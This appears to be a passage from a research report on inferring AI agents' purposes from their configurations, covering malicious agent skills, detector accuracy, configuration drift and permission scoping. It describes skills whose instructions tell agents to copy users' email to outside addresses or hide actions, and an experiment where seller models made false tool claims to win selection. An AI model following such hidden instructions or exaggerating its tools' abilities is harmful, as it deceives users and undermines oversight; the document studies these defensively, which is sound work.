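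Undeclared behaviour causes more serious mistakes because neither Dana nor a reader of the manifest has any sign of it. It often leaves the broad category unchanged. A classifier that labelled the PDF converter "document processing" would be right, but a reviewer who relied on the word "local" might approve it for confidential contracts. For the weather tool that fetches exchange rates, even the broad category would be wrong.

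An agent usually has several tools that indicate its purpose, so one bad description does limited damage. If `get_order` had a misleading description, Order Helper's prompt and its other tools would still indicate customer support. If an agent has only one tool and a vague prompt, the rest of its configuration can't make up for a bad description of that tool.

The shop could check Order Helper's tools thoroughly because it has the code for its own order and billing systems. It could ask both of DCIChecker's questions whenever a developer changes a tool, and correct the description before the new version goes live. For a tool on another company's server, the shop may have only the description. A reviewer could then use a test account to see whether a supposedly harmless request changes a record, but this would not show where the company sends the data.

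## Can a deliberately misleading configuration be recognised?

If the shop discovered that `get_order` was sending customers' addresses to a marketing company, it would know the description was wrong, but not why. The developer may have forgotten to mention the transfer or left it out so that nobody would object, and the code and description would be the same in either case.

Why a developer left something out affects how far a reader can trust everything else the developer wrote. A careless developer isn't trying to hide anything, so other artifacts often reveal what was omitted. For example, the README might name the marketing company. A deceptive developer can make the name, description and README support the same false account, so agreement between texts by the same developer is poor evidence that they are true.

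A deceptive developer can write anything in a tool's description, but the code still has to carry out the tool's real function. For example, code that collects addresses has to send them somewhere. A reader who has the code therefore has evidence that doesn't depend on the description, although the developer may have disguised the code or put part of it on a server that the reader can't inspect.

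### Text written for the agent

An agent acts on a skill's instructions, so a builder can use them to deceive the agent's user. In the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious, 84.2% of the harmful elements were in SKILL.md and only 8.5% were in executable code. One email skill included an instruction to copy messages to an outside address without asking or telling the user. Another banned the tool the agent uses to ask its user questions.

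An instruction to hide something from the user is better evidence of intent than a gap in a description, because few people would write such an instruction by accident. But Liu and colleagues counted just 20 secrecy instructions, so a reviewer who looked only for these would miss most of the malicious skills.

Similar wording can also be innocent. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, tested six programs that look for malicious skills. One false alarm came from an instruction to start the third phase of a task without asking the user's permission. The skill was meant to run its phases automatically.

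A language model that reviews an agent's configuration receives the same text as the agent, so its developers have to make sure that it treats instructions in that text as evidence and doesn't follow them.

### How researchers confirm malice

Liu and colleagues reduced 98,380 skills to 157 in three steps:

1. They searched the skills' code for suspicious patterns and had a language model check the instructions. This left 4,287 candidates.
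2. They ran each candidate in an isolated environment that contained fake passwords and keys, and recorded its network connections and changes to files. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, such as sending the fake keys to an outside address.
3. Two researchers independently read the logs and code of those 762 and compared them with the documentation. A skill counted as malicious only if both considered it at least probably so.

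The 157 skills are 0.16% of the collection. The true number is probably higher, because each test run lasted at most 60 seconds and some harmful code runs only after a particular event.

Of the 157 skills, 115 (73.2%) had at least one capability that nobody could have inferred from the public description. The other 42 had none, so comparing descriptions with behaviour would not have exposed them as deceptive. Liu and colleagues still consider this comparison the most useful check because, they argue, honest developers have no reason to hide what a skill does. But honest developers also forget to document capabilities, and the study did not measure how often this happens.

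Yang and colleagues reviewed the 157 skills with separate labels for intent and harm. They called a skill malicious if it showed intent to compromise the user, suspicious if they could not determine the intent, risky if the purpose was legitimate but the behaviour could cause harm, and benign otherwise. They confirmed 95 as malicious and reclassified 34 as benign, which leaves 28 as suspicious or risky. The registries had removed all 157 after Liu and colleagues reported them, but removal does not establish malicious intent, because a registry has good reason to remove a dangerous skill whatever its developer intended.

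Intent is often impossible to determine from the available records. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) sorted 182,699 records from existing sources by intent. It classed 8,779 as malicious and 29,840 as uncertain. Another 1,451 described a weakness but lacked enough evidence that anyone had put it there on purpose.

### Comparing declared and actual capabilities

Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, turned the comparison of description and behaviour into a comparison of two sets. They defined 29 capabilities, such as deleting files, sending data over the internet and reading credentials (passwords and keys). For each skill, D is the set of capabilities that the metadata declares, and A is the set found in the code and instructions. The sets can differ in two ways:

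- **Under-specification (A \ D):** the skill has a capability that it doesn't declare.
- **Over-specification (D \ A):** the skill declares a capability that it doesn't have.

Suppose the shop considers a skill that makes return labels for parcels:

| Capability | Declared | Actual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write files | Yes | Yes | Match |
| Delete files | Yes | No | Over-specification |
| Read credentials | No | Yes | Under-specification |
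| Send data over the internet | No | Yes | Under-specification |

The two undeclared capabilities look alarming, but the skill may only be logging in to the courier's website to request a label. It would have the same declared and undeclared capabilities if it sent the shop's password to a thief. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their software records what kind of data leaves and by what route, but not where it goes.

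The software builds the sets by applying fixed rules to code and metadata and using a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to read ordinary text. The model must quote a passage for each capability it reports, and the software discards any claim whose quotation doesn't appear in the skill.

Wu and colleagues applied this method to 49,943 skills from the registry for OpenClaw, an AI agent, and found 250,706 deviations, or differences between the two sets. They grouped similar deviations into clusters, and 80.0% of the skills had at least one clustered deviation. The share rises to 91.0% when unclustered deviations are included and skills with the same name are counted separately.

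These shares are much higher than the share of tools with inconsistent descriptions in Shi and colleagues' study, partly because a single undeclared capability is enough for a skill to be counted. Of the deviations, 28.7% are unlikely to hurt anyone, because they were capabilities that a skill without code had declared but did not mention in its instructions.

Two people checked a sample of 150 deviations without seeing the software's classification. Both reached a definite answer on 122, and the evidence supported the claimed capability in 87.7% to 97.5% of those, depending on how their 12 disagreements are counted. Two AI models that had played no part in the extraction were stricter, upholding an average of 61.1% of the capability claims in a different sample.

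### Oversight or malice?

At least four in five skills contain mismatches, so a reviewer needs a way to tell the harmless ones from the rest. Wu and colleagues classified 163,754 of the clustered deviations by their likely cause. Fifteen fixed rules labelled 45.9% of the clustered deviations, and Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the others after reading all the deviations in a skill together. This process attributed 81.1% to developer oversight and 18.9% to adversarial intent. The oversight figure includes 8,004 deviations that the classifier labelled ambiguous. Without them, the split is 80.1% to 19.9%.

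Nobody checked these labels against the developers' actual intentions. The human study covered only whether a skill had the claimed capability, and according to the paper's limitations section, the intent labels were not validated. The 81.1% and 18.9% therefore come from a classifier with an unknown error rate. They are also percentages of deviations, not skills, and a single malicious skill can contribute several deviations.

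The labels could be wrong because of the rules that assign them. One rule labels the combination of credentials and outgoing network traffic as credential theft, which would fit the return-label skill even if it only contacted the courier. Credential theft is the largest adversarial category, with 8.2% of all classified deviations. Another rule treats every undeclared capability that manipulates an agent's instructions as hijacking, so the high share of deviations labelled adversarial in that group (96%) is unsurprising.

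Yang and colleagues found the same weakness in other detectors. Access to credentials or local data accounted for 36% of the false-alarm findings they examined, and nearly half of those findings concerned normal use of a service. One detector blocked a phone-call skill because the skill sent a key back to the company that had issued it.

The classifier can also make the opposite error and count deception as an oversight, because a deceptive developer's omission can look just like a forgetful one's. Wu and colleagues' figures make it plausible that most mismatches are innocent, but they can't establish what proportion are.

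### Detecting malicious skills

Wu and colleagues also used the two sets to detect malicious skills. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 each skill and its list of capabilities, and the model judged whether the skill was malicious. A fixed rule could override a verdict of "safe" if the structural evidence was serious enough. The researchers tested this on one source of real skills and two sources of synthetic attacks, which they generated with published methods.

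| Source | Malicious skills | Benign skills | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real skills | 44 | 410 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Skill-Inject (synthetic attacks) | 160 | 42 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| SkillJect (synthetic attacks) | 200 | 50 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| All | 404 | 502 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The overall recall of 93% is weak evidence of how well the method catches real attacks, because 89% of the malicious skills were synthetic. It caught 28 of the 44 real ones (64%). With so few cases, the true recall on real attacks could be anywhere from about 49% to 76%.

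The 44 skills came from Liu and colleagues' collection. Most of the original files had disappeared, and Wu and colleagues could retrieve only 56. They dropped 12 of those as possibly mislabelled because they found no malicious behaviour when they ran and read them.

Collections of real malicious skills are also narrow. Of the 703 in *MalSkillBench*, only 193 remained after Yang and colleagues removed duplicates. One detector's recall differed by 66 percentage points between the real skills alone and the whole benchmark, so a score from either kind of sample may not predict how well a detector will catch new attacks.

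As with CHABADA's alerts about phone apps, precision depends on how common the malicious cases are. Nearly 10% of the real skills in Wu and colleagues' test were malicious, a much higher share than most registries probably have. The formula for another share is:

precision = (recall × share malicious) / (recall × share malicious + false-positive rate × share benign)

The method flagged 10 of the 410 benign skills, a false-positive rate of 2.4%. In a registry of 10,000 skills, of which 1% are malicious, it would flag about 64 of the 100 malicious skills and about 241 of the 9,900 benign ones. About 64 of the 305 flagged skills would therefore be malicious, a precision of 21%.

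| Share of skills that are malicious | Caught, per 10,000 skills | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16%, as Liu and colleagues confirmed | 10 | 244 | 4% |
| 1% | 64 | 241 | 21% |
| 1.9%, from a count by the security company Snyk that *MalSkillBench* cites | 121 | 239 | 34% |
| 9.7%, as in the test | 617 | 220 | 74% |

The 21% precision at a 1% share is a rough estimate because it is based on ten false alarms. Allowing for chance variation in that count alone, precision could be between about 13% and 33%.

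Even if only one in five listed skills is malicious, the list is still useful to a reviewer, who would read 305 skills instead of 10,000. It would be a poor basis for automatic removal, because about four legitimate skills would be removed for every malicious one. The 36 malicious skills that the method missed would also stay in the registry without a warning.

The comparison of capabilities helped. Without it, the same model caught only 14 of the 44 real malicious skills, though it wrongly flagged only two benign ones. If 1% of 10,000 skills were malicious, those rates would give about 32 correct alerts and 48 false ones.

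Other detectors have the same difficulty. The best detector in Yang and colleagues' study missed 7.0% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of benign ones. If 1% of skills were malicious, only about 13% of those it flagged would be malicious. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills. All five flagged only 33 of the 8,402 skills that at least one of them flagged.

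### A good story can excuse bad evidence

Checking a skill's capabilities against its stated purpose should reduce false alarms. For example, a skill that makes phone calls needs a key for the phone service, so a reviewer who knows its purpose won't mistake the key for a sign of theft. But the builder of a deceptive configuration writes the stated purpose, and a model may judge harmful behaviour legitimate because it fits that purpose.

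One of the real skills in Wu and colleagues' test edited presentations, and its declared access was limited to files, but a disguised line of code gave an outsider control of the computer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both judged the skill safe, and Sonnet described the suspicious capabilities as "all necessary for its core functionality". The fixed rule overrode the verdict because its result did not depend on the skill's supposed purpose.

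Yang and colleagues studied two detectors in which a language model examines a skill step by step. In 85% of one detector's misses and 79% of the other's, the model had identified the threat but then classified it as harmless or outside its task. A reviewer should therefore see any threats the model identified as well as its final verdict.

Evidence from outside the skill can help. Holzbauer and colleagues took 2,887 cases that two scanners had flagged and had a model compare each skill with the GitHub project around it. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This suggests that many alerts were false, and two people who inspected 18 of the projects considered all of them benign. But the check counted a case as suspicious only if the project as a whole looked suspicious, so it could miss a harmful skill in an otherwise legitimate project. Holzbauer and colleagues also point out that attackers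 can write a convincing project.

Evidence about the publisher may be harder to fake than text. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) examined 206 skills that the ClawHub marketplace had classed as malicious. A scanner that checks the meaning of a skill's text for risks found no issue in 192 of them, and 24.3% had no alert from any scanner. The marketplace had based its verdicts on the skills' origin, metadata and moderation records. If those verdicts were right, someone reading only the configuration would probably not have recognised these skills as malicious.

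### Exaggeration without an instruction to lie

A false description doesn't need a careless or malicious author. Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, tested what AI agents write when they compete to have their tools chosen. The experiment worked as follows:

1. The researchers took ten real tools that offer data from Amazon and ten that offer data from Instagram. They ran each tool on 30 products or accounts to find out which of 12 kinds of information, such as price or rating, it returned.
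2. They gave each tool a seller agent. The seller saw the vendor's original description, the tool's input schema, one real output, all the competing descriptions and the number of times buyers had chosen each tool.
3. They told the seller that its objective was to be selected more often in the next round, and that it could rewrite the description or keep it. The prompt did not mention honesty or exaggeration.
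4. Buyer agents received 360 questions per round and chose a tool for each from the descriptions alone. Sellers could rewrite their descriptions before each of 19 rounds.

The researchers measured two kinds of false claim. A seller overclaimed when it listed a field that the tool returned for fewer than half of the products or accounts. It made an unsupported claim when the sample output in its own prompt contradicted what it said. A seller could overclaim in good faith if the sample happened to include a field that the tool rarely returns, but a seller that made an unsupported claim had been given evidence against it.

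All five seller models ended up overclaiming more than the original vendors. On Amazon, four of the models raised the number of overclaimed fields per description from 0.4 to between 0.9 and 1.6, and Gemini 3.8 Flash raised it to 5.6. Gemini's final Amazon descriptions also had 4.7 unsupported claims each, while the other models' had at most 0.8, close to the vendors' original 0.5.

With the four milder models, buyers did about as well as before, and often better, because the new descriptions named more of the fields that the tools did return. With Gemini, the sellers copied each other until buyers could hardly tell the tools apart. For Amazon questions, the rate at which buyers chose a tool that could answer fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from choosing at random.

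One Amazon tool was a database of sellers' contact details and could not answer any of the questions. By the fourth round, the Gemini model selling it was describing it as a product search tool, and buyers chose it up to 53 times in a round. The model twice went back to describing it as a contact database. Each time, buyers stopped choosing it, and the model soon copied its competitors again. Anyone who inferred the tool's purpose from the product search description would have put it in the wrong category.

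The researchers then changed the instruction in shorter Amazon runs with one of the buyers:

| Seller model | Instruction | Unsupported claims per description | Questions the chosen tool could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Be selected more often | 3.9 | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | The same, but describe only what the tool returns | 0.8 | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Revenue depends entirely on being selected | 5.4 | 30% |
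| GPT-5.6 Sol | Be selected more often | 0.5 | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same, but describe only what the tool returns | 0.6 | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Revenue depends entirely on being selected | 0.5 | 92% |

One sentence was enough to restrain Gemini, but the vendor writes the instructions and may have no reason to include that sentence. Buyers in a real store might be harder to mislead because they could also see reviews, prices and publishers' names, which the experiment hid. Still, the experiment shows that an ordinary commercial instruction can lead some models to write false descriptions.

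Neither oversight nor malice explains these descriptions. The instruction did not ask for false claims, but the sellers were rewarded for them, so the claims weren't random mistakes. Suppose Dana asked a model to get more colleagues to use Order Helper, and it wrote a new description offering refunds and address changes that the agent can't handle. If a reviewer asked whether she had meant to mislead anyone, she could truthfully say no. The reviewer would learn more by asking what she had told the model to do.

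## How does an inferred purpose go out of date?

An inferred purpose can become wrong without anyone making a mistake or misleading anybody. Suppose a reviewer read Order Helper's prompt in March and recorded its purpose as "Answers customers' questions about order status". If nobody checks the record again, it may be inaccurate by December.

Engineers who run cloud systems call a similar problem configuration drift. They write files that declare which servers, networks and permissions they want, and a program such as Terraform sets them up. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) explains how the running system then diverges from the files. A bug can leave a server without some of its permissions, an automatic update can alter a setting, or an engineer can change a setting by hand in an emergency and never update the file.

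Engineers can remove drift in infrastructure by applying the file again, because the file is the standard. An agent's prompt is a less certain standard, since if Order Helper's prompt and the shop's practice differ, the prompt may be what needs correcting. The comparison is also harder to automate. A program can check whether a server has the right permissions, but not whether "order status" still covers everything the shop wants from its agent.

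An agent can drift away from its recorded purpose in three ways:

| What changes | Example | Effect on the purpose recorded in March |
|---|---|---|
| The configuration | In June, Dana finally adds the late-parcel rule to the prompt | It leaves out refunds |
| The surroundings | The shop starts selling subscriptions, and the billing team extends `update_billing_record` so that it can cancel them | It still matches the prompt, but the agent can now do something the reviewer never considered |
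| The use | In March, most customers ask where their parcels are. By autumn, most ask about the returns policy | It still matches the prompt, but not most of the agent's work |

### How often builders edit the text

Most of the evidence on drift concerns coding agents, because many of their context files and skills are in public repositories that record every change. Companies rarely publish the history of a support agent's prompt.

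*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 context files from 1,925 repositories. Depending on the coding tool, 59% to 67% of the files had more than one commit (a saved set of changes). The median gap between edits was about a day for Claude Code and Codex files and about three days for GitHub Copilot files.

Most edits were small additions. For Claude Code files, the median edit added 57 words, while the median deletion was under 15 words for every tool. In a random sample of 100 edits, 66 added new instructions and at most 19 deleted instructions. Two inspectors labelled the sample, and a third settled their disagreements. Old lines therefore tend to stay beside new ones, and a single file can contain instructions from several stages of a project.

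Other files never change. In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) looked at context files from 100 of the most popular open-source projects that had one. They found that 24 of the files had only one commit, although work on all 24 projects had continued, with more than 1,500 later commits in two of them. They call this problem "Init Fossilization", after the `/init` command that has a coding agent write the first version of the file. But they did not compare the 24 files with the code, so some may still be accurate. A file that covers only lasting conventions may not need an update.

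*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) reports that 38% of 3,602 context files had never been edited. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a study of 441 company repositories in which the share was 73.8%. The files had existed for different lengths of time, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But if the company figure is typical, businesses neglect these files more than popular open-source projects do.

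Even frequent edits may not change an agent's purpose. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found testing instructions in 75.9% of the 332 files whose content they labelled, but instructions about the agent's role or behaviour in only 24.1%. Adding a test command doesn't change what a coding agent is for. A support agent's prompt is mostly about its job, so an edit there is more likely to change its purpose.

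Edits to skills often concern the job itself. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evolution*, sampled 7,959 skill files and found at least two versions of 40% of them. The 40% figure is a minimum, because they counted a file as unrevised if they could not download its repository. Of the revisions, 55% changed a rule or procedure.

To measure the effect of such changes, Wang and colleagues took rules that builders had added to skills and had a model write requests for which each rule mattered. They then gave 16 models the old or the new version of the skill. The new version raised the share of answers that followed the rule by 41 percentage points on average. For example, a line added to a note-organising skill told the agent to read an index of projects. None of 80 answers referred to the index with the old version, but 43 did with the new one. The effect on agents' actions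 was about half as large when the agents could decide whether to load the skill.

### Text about things that have moved

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, use the term "context rot" for the growing gap between a context file and the project it describes. They searched for one kind of rot, references to code that no longer exists, with a program originally written to check READMEs. It works in three steps:

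1. It extracts everything in the current context file that looks like the name of a function, file or other piece of code.
2. It searches for each name in the code as it was when the context file first appeared, and again in the current code.
3. If a name was in the old code but is missing from the current code, it marks the reference as stale.

The program flagged at least one stale reference in 82 of 356 randomly chosen repositories (23.0%). But it flagged only 230 of the 18,048 references it could check (1.27%), and the median affected repository had one. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the flagged references and judged 32 of them (64%) to be stale. If that rate holds for all 230, about 0.8% of the references checked were out of date. Many of the false positives were ordinary English words that happened to appear in the old code.

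The method also misses stale references added after the file's first version. Treude and Baltes treat the 23.0% as a sign that this kind of check is feasible, not as a measure of how common the problem is.

Ghimire and Damian followed references over time. They checked 41,090 references to folders and files in the context files of 3,346 projects and could not find 5.3% of the paths. After reviewing a sample by hand, they estimated that 2.2% were real errors, similar to the 3.5% they estimated for READMEs. Slightly more than half of the incorrect references were wrong from the start.

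The study followed 44,732 paths that were correct when written, for a median of 1.7 months each. In that time, 2.6% became stale. Developers fixed 61% of the stale paths, usually in the same commit that moved the code. The rest had been stale for a median of 59 days when the study ended. So developers tend to fix a stale path immediately or leave it for a long time.

These figures are reassuring about coding agents, but they may not apply to other agents. A developer who moves a folder can search the repository for its old name, but Order Helper's prompt contains no such names. If the shop closed the team that takes over difficult questions, the instruction to pass them to "a colleague" would be out of date, and neither of these checks would detect the problem.

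### Rules that describe a plan

Ghimire and Damian also studied 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others, such as a rule that user-interface code must not read the database directly. They confirmed that the code already broke 33 of the rules (18%) on the day the rules were written. The true share is probably higher, because 5 of 40 rules that had seemed to hold turned out to be broken. Only four of the 184 rules appeared to hold at first and break later.

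In 26 of the 33 confirmed cases, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first context file. Some of these rules described a plan. For example, one project banned a library of interface components because the team was removing it. The code imported the library 132 times when the team wrote the rule, and still 74 times at the end of the study.

A mismatch between a text and the system it describes is therefore only weak evidence that the text is old. The text may describe what the builder hopes to achieve, in which case it is better evidence of intent than the current system. Suppose Order Helper's prompt said "Do not use email; customers receive updates in the app", but the agent had `send_email`. The shop might have added the tool after writing the prompt, or it might be about to remove the tool. The dates when the prompt was written and the tool was added would help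 to show which.

### When an agent follows outdated instructions

An outdated text can still control what an agent does. Xu and Wu tested this with 40 small Python projects in which the context file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. In one project, the file specified `print` for reporting messages, while the code used a logging system. The projects covered 16 kinds of convention. For each kind, some projects swapped which convention was in the file and which was in the code, so that a model's own preferences would not favour either side.

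Two coding agents added a feature to each project: Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running on GPT-6 Sol. Every feature required four or five choices between the two conventions. In half of the 320 runs, the user's own instruction file also contained a sentence telling the agent to follow the code if the documentation disagreed with it, and to report each conflict.

Without the sentence, 90.1% of the choices followed the outdated file and 4.2% followed the code. The sentence reversed this:

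| Result | Claude Code, without sentence | Claude Code, with sentence | Codex CLI, without sentence | Codex CLI, with sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

Claude Code nearly always noticed the conflict but usually followed the file. Codex CLI sometimes rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's original tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs. With the sentence, the tests passed in every run.

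Xu and Wu attribute the results to how the agents receive the two sources. The context file reaches the model as an instruction, but the code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions, so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because there could be other reasons why a model obeys a direct sentence about which source to follow.

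The one-sentence fix assumes that the file is the outdated source, which was true by design in these projects. In the project that was removing its interface library, the fix could lead an agent to keep using the library because the existing code still used it. The agent would at least report the conflict, and a developer could then correct it.

Outdated text doesn't always have this much influence. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied three real instructions that had become wrong when developers moved code. In 732 runs, two models worked on 22 bug-fixing tasks with the outdated instruction, a corrected one or none. The models used an outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs and an outdated procedure in about two thirds. They never used an outdated code location, because the tasks didn't require it.

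The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, so the problem did not show in their success rate. With the outdated test command, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed about two more tool calls per run than with the correct one. In 19 of its 40 runs, its first check of the fix ran no tests at all. No agent corrected the instruction file, so the next agent would have had the same trouble.

The two experiments suggest that an outdated instruction has the most effect when the agent can still carry it out. `print` still works, so an agent can follow the old convention without an error. A command that points to a missing folder fails, and the agent looks for another way.

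Suppose Dana's June edit told Order Helper to refund the delivery charge on parcels more than two days late. In October, the shop changes the limit to five days, but nobody updates the prompt. The agent will probably keep applying the two-day limit, because nothing prevents it. Someone who reads the prompt in December would predict the agent's behaviour correctly but be wrong about what the shop wants.

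### Comparing dated versions

An inventory can detect changes to the text automatically. One design is KYA, short for "Know Your Agents", an open-source system for overseeing AI agents. Quadri (2026), in *KYA*, describes the method:

1. The software selects the fields that affect what the agent may do. The paper gives their number as 18, though its list contains 19, including the name, description, system prompt, model, tools and access level. It leaves out details such as usage counters, which change all the time.
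2. It puts the fields into a standard format and calculates a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint. Changing a single character produces a different hash.
3. It saves a dated copy of the configuration. Each copy has two dates, one for when the change happened and one for when the system recorded it, so a long gap can reveal a delay or a false date. The software never deletes old copies.
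4. At the next check, it calculates the hash again. If the hash is the same, it stops. If not, it lists the fields that differ and asks a person to review them.

An inventory of purposes could add a fifth step, in which a model infers the purpose again from the new version. After Dana's June edit, the record might look like this, with invented hashes:

| Field | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | `7c1e…` | `b940…` |
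| System prompt | Three sentences about order status | The same, plus a sentence about refunds for late parcels |
| Tools | Four | The same four |
| Inferred purpose | Answers questions about order status | Answers questions about order status and refunds delivery charges on late parcels |

The model should read both versions of the configuration on the same day. If a newer model read only the June version, its summary might differ from the March one because the model had changed. The wording is also likely to differ slightly, so a reviewer should look for added or missing tasks.

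The choice of baseline version also matters. If Dana added one task a month, each edit might look too minor to review, but within a year Order Helper could be managing customers' whole accounts. Comparing each new version with the last one a person approved would reveal the accumulated change.

The hashed fields have to include everything the agent reads. KYA's list has no separate entry for skills or context files, so a company whose agents use them would need to add their full text. Tools need their full definitions included too, because if the inventory stores only their names, `update_billing_record` could gain a new parameter without changing the hash.

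Dutta and Moharir (2026) used AgentRiskBOM, a structured inventory of an agent's tools, permissions, memory, approval rules and logging, to test how well version comparison detects changes. They described 13 open-source agents in this format and made up to three random changes to each description, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or turning off logging. Their software found all 33 changes and identified the type of each correctly.

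This was an easy test, because the researchers changed the same fields that the software compares. It shows that the comparison works when changes are declared accurately. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that incomplete declarations can hide risks. They don't report how often the software raises false alarms, or include rewording a prompt in their list of changes. AgentRiskBOM stores a hash of the prompt, so a reviewer would learn that the prompt had changed but would need the text to see whether the purpose had.

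### Changes that leave the text the same

A hash is useful only for changes to the text it covers. Quadri names three kinds of drift that KYA's comparison does not catch: a model that behaves differently after an update, a tool that returns different data, and a change in the documents that an agent searches. Order Helper could be affected by all three and by several others:

| Change | Does the hash change? | What could reveal it |
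|---|---|---|
| Dana corrects a spelling mistake | Yes, but the purpose stays the same | Reading the difference |
| The platform updates the model but keeps its name | No | Asking the agent the same test questions before and after |
| Developers change the code behind a tool but not its description | No | A hash of the code, if the shop has it |
| The shop rewrites its help pages | No | A record of changes to the pages |
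| Customers start asking mainly about returns | No | The logs |
| The shop decides to stop refunding delivery charges | No | Asking Dana |

A model update matters most when the prompt is vague, since in Yang, Shi and colleagues' tests, updates were more likely to hurt performance on requirements the prompt didn't state. If Order Helper refuses to write school essays only because of how its current model behaves, an update could change that while the configuration stays the same.

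A tool's description can become inaccurate when the code behind it changes. The developers of the billing system know when they extend `update_billing_record`, but they may not know which agents use it. An inventory of each agent's tools could be used to notify the people responsible for those agents. The best time to notify them is when the tool changes, since Ghimire and Damian found that developers who don't correct a stale path right away often leave it for months.

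A change in use is harder to define, because no edit marks when it happens. KYA covers one case by recording whether a person oversaw each run. Quadri gives the example of an agent that is set up for partial human oversight but runs on its own 90% of the time. KYA's record wouldn't reveal a shift from order questions to returns questions. To detect that shift, the shop would have to sort its customers' requests by topic and compare each topic's share from month to month.

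The checks can also fail. Abuzakuk and colleagues point out that a faulty tool can look like drift, because both produce missing or unexpected values. If a platform's connection to the inventory broke, Order Helper might appear to have lost all four of its tools. Their system, RIVA, reaches a conclusion only after checking the same fact in at least two different ways. RIVA succeeded 50.0% of the time on average on cloud-engineering tasks in which some monitoring tools returned nothing, compared with 27.3% for an ordinary agent.

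Since no single check covers every kind of drift, each inferred purpose in an inventory should have a date and the hash of the configuration it came from. If the hash no longer matches, the inventory can mark the purpose as unconfirmed until someone has looked at the new version. The date is needed because the model, the tools, the customers' questions and what the shop wants may all have changed a year after the purpose was inferred, even if the hash still matches.

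## What do permissions and behaviour show that configuration cannot?

If Order Helper's configuration has the same hash in December as in March, the text can't show whether the agent's job has changed. A reviewer who wants to find out has four further kinds of evidence, listed here roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

| Evidence | What it might show about Order Helper | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
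| Effective permissions | The billing system lets the agent change only the delivery charge | A query to each connected system |
| The runtime's treatment of the configuration | The platform ignores a limit written in a skill | Reading its documentation, or a test run |
| Logged tool calls | The agent set the delivery charge on a late order to zero | Storing and reading logs that contain customers' data |
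| Observed effects | The money reached the customer | Access to other systems' records, or an isolated copy of them |

### Comparing purpose with access

The systems an agent connects to apply their own rules to its requests, and the actions they allow are its effective permissions. The schema of `update_billing_record` accepts any field, but the billing system might let Order Helper's account change only the delivery charge. That restriction would be good evidence that the agent was meant to handle refunds, because somebody had to choose that field.

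A broad permission is much weaker evidence of an agent's purpose than a narrow one. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) explains that many companies set up an agent like an employee's computer, with every permission its role might need. Those permissions reflect the department's work more than the agent's.

Products such as Silverfort's compare an agent's access with its stated purpose and flag the excess. The result can be wrong in two ways if the stated purpose is wrong:

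| What Dana wants | Stated purpose | Result for the billing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Order status only | Order status | Correctly flagged |
| Order status and refunds | Order status | Wrongly flagged |
| Order status only | Order status and refunds | Wrongly accepted |
| Order status and refunds | Order status and refunds | Correctly accepted |

The comparison uses the stated purpose as the standard for judging access, so it can't show whether that purpose is right. More detailed permission data would not correct either mistake. The reviewer needs evidence of the purpose from another source, such as Dana or the agent's work.

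Some excess access is also unavoidable. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out that a set of permissions covering all of an agent's tasks will often exceed what any one task needs. If Order Helper issues a refund in one session out of 500, it doesn't need the billing tool in the other 499.

### Predicting the permissions for each task

A company could instead decide an agent's permissions afresh for each task. Noyan tested a system that grants a permission only if it passes three checks:

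1. A "role ceiling" lists the permissions that the department may have.
2. A classifier reads the description of the task and predicts which permissions it needs.
3. Fixed rules remove risky combinations, such as reading a database and contacting a website, in departments whose work doesn't call for both.

The test used 600 synthetic tasks from an invented company with six departments. Each task had a label showing which of 15 permissions it needed. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large on 500 of the tasks, then tested both it and Claude Haiku 4.5 on the other 100. Haiku's prompt included six examples.

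| Result on 100 tasks | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Denied at least one permission they needed | 21% | 11% |
| Given at least one permission they didn't need | 23% | 42% |

Noyan also weighted each permission by its risk and measured how much of the total risk each check removed. The role ceiling removed 27.9%. Adding the RoBERTa classifier raised this to 84.4%, so the task was a much better guide to necessary access than the department.

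But the 84.4% includes permissions that the tasks needed, and a system that denied everything would score 100%. With both checks in place, 23% of tasks lacked a permission they needed. Before the experiments, Noyan set a standard for practical use: fewer than 10% of tasks could be wrongly denied a permission, and precision had to be at least 0.90. Neither model met this standard at any setting.

A task that was wrongly denied a permission would fail unless someone approved the request, and people may approve such requests too readily. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

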